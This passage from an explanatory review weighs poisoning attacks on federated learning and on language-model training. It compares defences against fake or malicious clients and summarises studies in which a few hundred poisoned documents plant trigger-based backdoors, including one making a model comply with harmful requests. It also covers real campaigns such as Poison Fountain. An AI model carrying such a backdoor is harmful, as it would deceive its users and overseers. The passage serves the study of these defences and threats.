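In simulations with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake ones reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing. With 100 fake clients, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32% under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many fake clients there were. Adding norm bounding to the trimmed mean did not stop the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, accuracy was 85% without an attack and at most 68% with one, whatever limit the server used.

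Controlling 10% of the phones that use a billion-user keyboard would take 100 million fake phones, so these results don't show that someone could attack such a keyboard this way. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out, and say that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows that platforms can catch huge numbers of fake accounts, but also that people create them on that scale. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a range of attackers who differ in cost and in the damage they can do, with those who use fake clients at the cheap end.

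Fake clients are a more immediate concern for a new app with a few thousand users, or for open training runs that accept updates from anyone.

### Backdoors and small groups of organisations

The production study covers only untargeted attacks, and its conclusions don't apply to backdoors. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, while untargeted label flipping barely affects even an undefended system.

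Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 of 80,000 clients to plant a word-prediction backdoor that worked half the time. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, but the server used plain averaging. Against norm bounding, the edge-case attacks by Wang and colleagues needed 0.5% to 1% of clients, which would be 5 to 10 million phones in the keyboard example. Neurotoxin needed only one malicious client per round, but each round had ten clients, and one attacker would have far less influence in a round of 5,000. Backdoors are thus a bigger worry than untargeted attacks, but these experiments don't show that a backdoor would work in a very large system with norm bounding.

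In a group of 20 hospitals, by contrast, a single malicious member is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations and found that data poisoning by a small share of their customers or patients had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test false updates in this setting, but they argue that such attacks are unlikely because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside an organisation's systems for a long time. Their argument is about how likely a break-in is, and plain averaging offers no protection if one happens.

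### Tests with many attackers

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues tests systems closer to the hospital example, with small federations in which every client takes part in every round. It covers every combination of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods, and similar or heterogeneous data, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table gives averages over all settings. Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

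| Aggregation | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks and backdoors, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

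Norm bounding, which looked sufficient for a phone keyboard, helps noticeably against untargeted attacks here but barely helps against backdoors. Multi-Krum does well against backdoors, but on MNIST it does worse than plain averaging against model poisoning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for heterogeneous data. Under model poisoning, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy on such data, and the next best defences averaged about 66%. The conclusion is somewhat too strong, because these averages include CIFAR-10, where accuracy was not much above 70% even without an attack. When clients trained for several passes per round on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, Multi-Krum, the median and three other defences kept 71% to 75% accuracy under model poisoning, about the same as without an attack. The conclusion fits the MNIST results better.

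The benchmark and the production study don't contradict each other, because they test largely different conditions. In the benchmark, Zhang, Liu and colleagues include the attackers in every round and test no share of attackers below 10%, which is a thousand times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for false updates. An operator of a large phone network can reasonably rely on the production study for untargeted attacks, but the benchmark is more relevant to a consortium of 20 banks.

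Within a single system, Khan and colleagues also found that the damage depends on the share of attackers. They trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, with about 300,000 users as clients. An attack by 20% of clients, or 60,000 users, did serious damage under plain averaging. Small shares did none, although the paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. The two studies are not fully independent, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote both.

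### Flawed tests can mislead in both directions

Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found flaws, some of which make the defences look better than they are. About half the papers used similar data for all clients, which makes defence easier. Results also depend heavily on the dataset. With 20% of clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than one point on MNIST but up to 50 on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, a defence based on clients' past updates, caught every attacker on MNIST and none on FEMNIST.

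Other flaws make attacks look more dangerous than they are. About 40% of the papers used a slow training method in which each client computes only one gradient per round, which gives attackers many more rounds to do damage. In one earlier study, an attack on such a system lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. When Khan and colleagues used a faster method, the model reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. Only 24% of the papers tested systems with very many clients.

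Finally, 96% of the papers did not report how well the model worked for individual clients. A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large loss for a few clients.

### Shares and absolute numbers

The percentage of training data an attacker controls may be the wrong measure for some attacks. Language models learn from billions of words of web text, and researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

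In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. In each poisoned document, a trigger phrase was followed by random text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

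Fine-tuning gave similar results. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

One likely reason is that hardly any clean text contradicts the poison, as with edge-case backdoors. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. If the first explanation is right, the share of poisoned text should matter more when clean text covers the same subject as the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which used poisoned comments in public discussions to make models prefer one of two named entities, fits this pattern. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 points when 0.001% of the text was poisoned, 9.5 at 0.01% and 18.6 at 0.1%.

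Even for triggers, the effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor made models answer in German when the user had a particular name. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough for one 8-billion-parameter model, but 400 were not. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor still worked when there were 400,000 clean ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison also depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

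A broader version of the 250-document result has since reached business readers. According to the summary of Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026), fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoor only produced gibberish, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

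More recent experiments suggest that this later training matters a lot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that, in models that act as agents, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data gave the backdoor a success rate of about 20% after all later stages of training. With 0.01% or less poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. In the propaganda study, the smallest model kept about 40% of the poison's effect after training to follow instructions, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

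Getting 250 documents onto the web is easy, though they also have to pass the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a training dataset takes from Wikipedia. For language models trained on web text, the number of poisoned documents needed is probably not the attacker's main obstacle. It is harder to plant a behavior that survives the rest of training and is more useful to the attacker than making the model produce gibberish.

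This result doesn't transfer directly to federated learning. A federated server can limit each client's influence in each round, so 250 malicious clients among a billion would have very little effect. The result matters more for public training runs in which each participant supplies text or answers.

### Attempts and shown effects

The best-known incident in a system that interacted with the public involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the messages came from a function that repeated whatever users told it to say, so it is unclear how far users changed what Tay had learned and how far they dictated its posts.

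Of the two NIST cases described earlier, the VirusTotal incident is better evidence of successful poisoning because it led to actual errors. The Gmail case shows an attempt, but not how much damage it did.

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to sabotage language models. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' web crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) relays a claim that the group's members work for major US AI companies. It reports no effect on any model and notes that companies may be able to filter the code out.

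A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. They changed the product's output, but probably not by affecting training. Search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved when someone asks a question, so a false page can change the answer without changing the model.

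No attack on a deployed federated system appears to be publicly documented. The production study, the benchmark, *MPAF* and the critique by Khan and colleagues all rely on simulations, partly because the data in real systems is private. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that the model could have reached 85%, and a backdoor that few people trigger would be even harder to notice.
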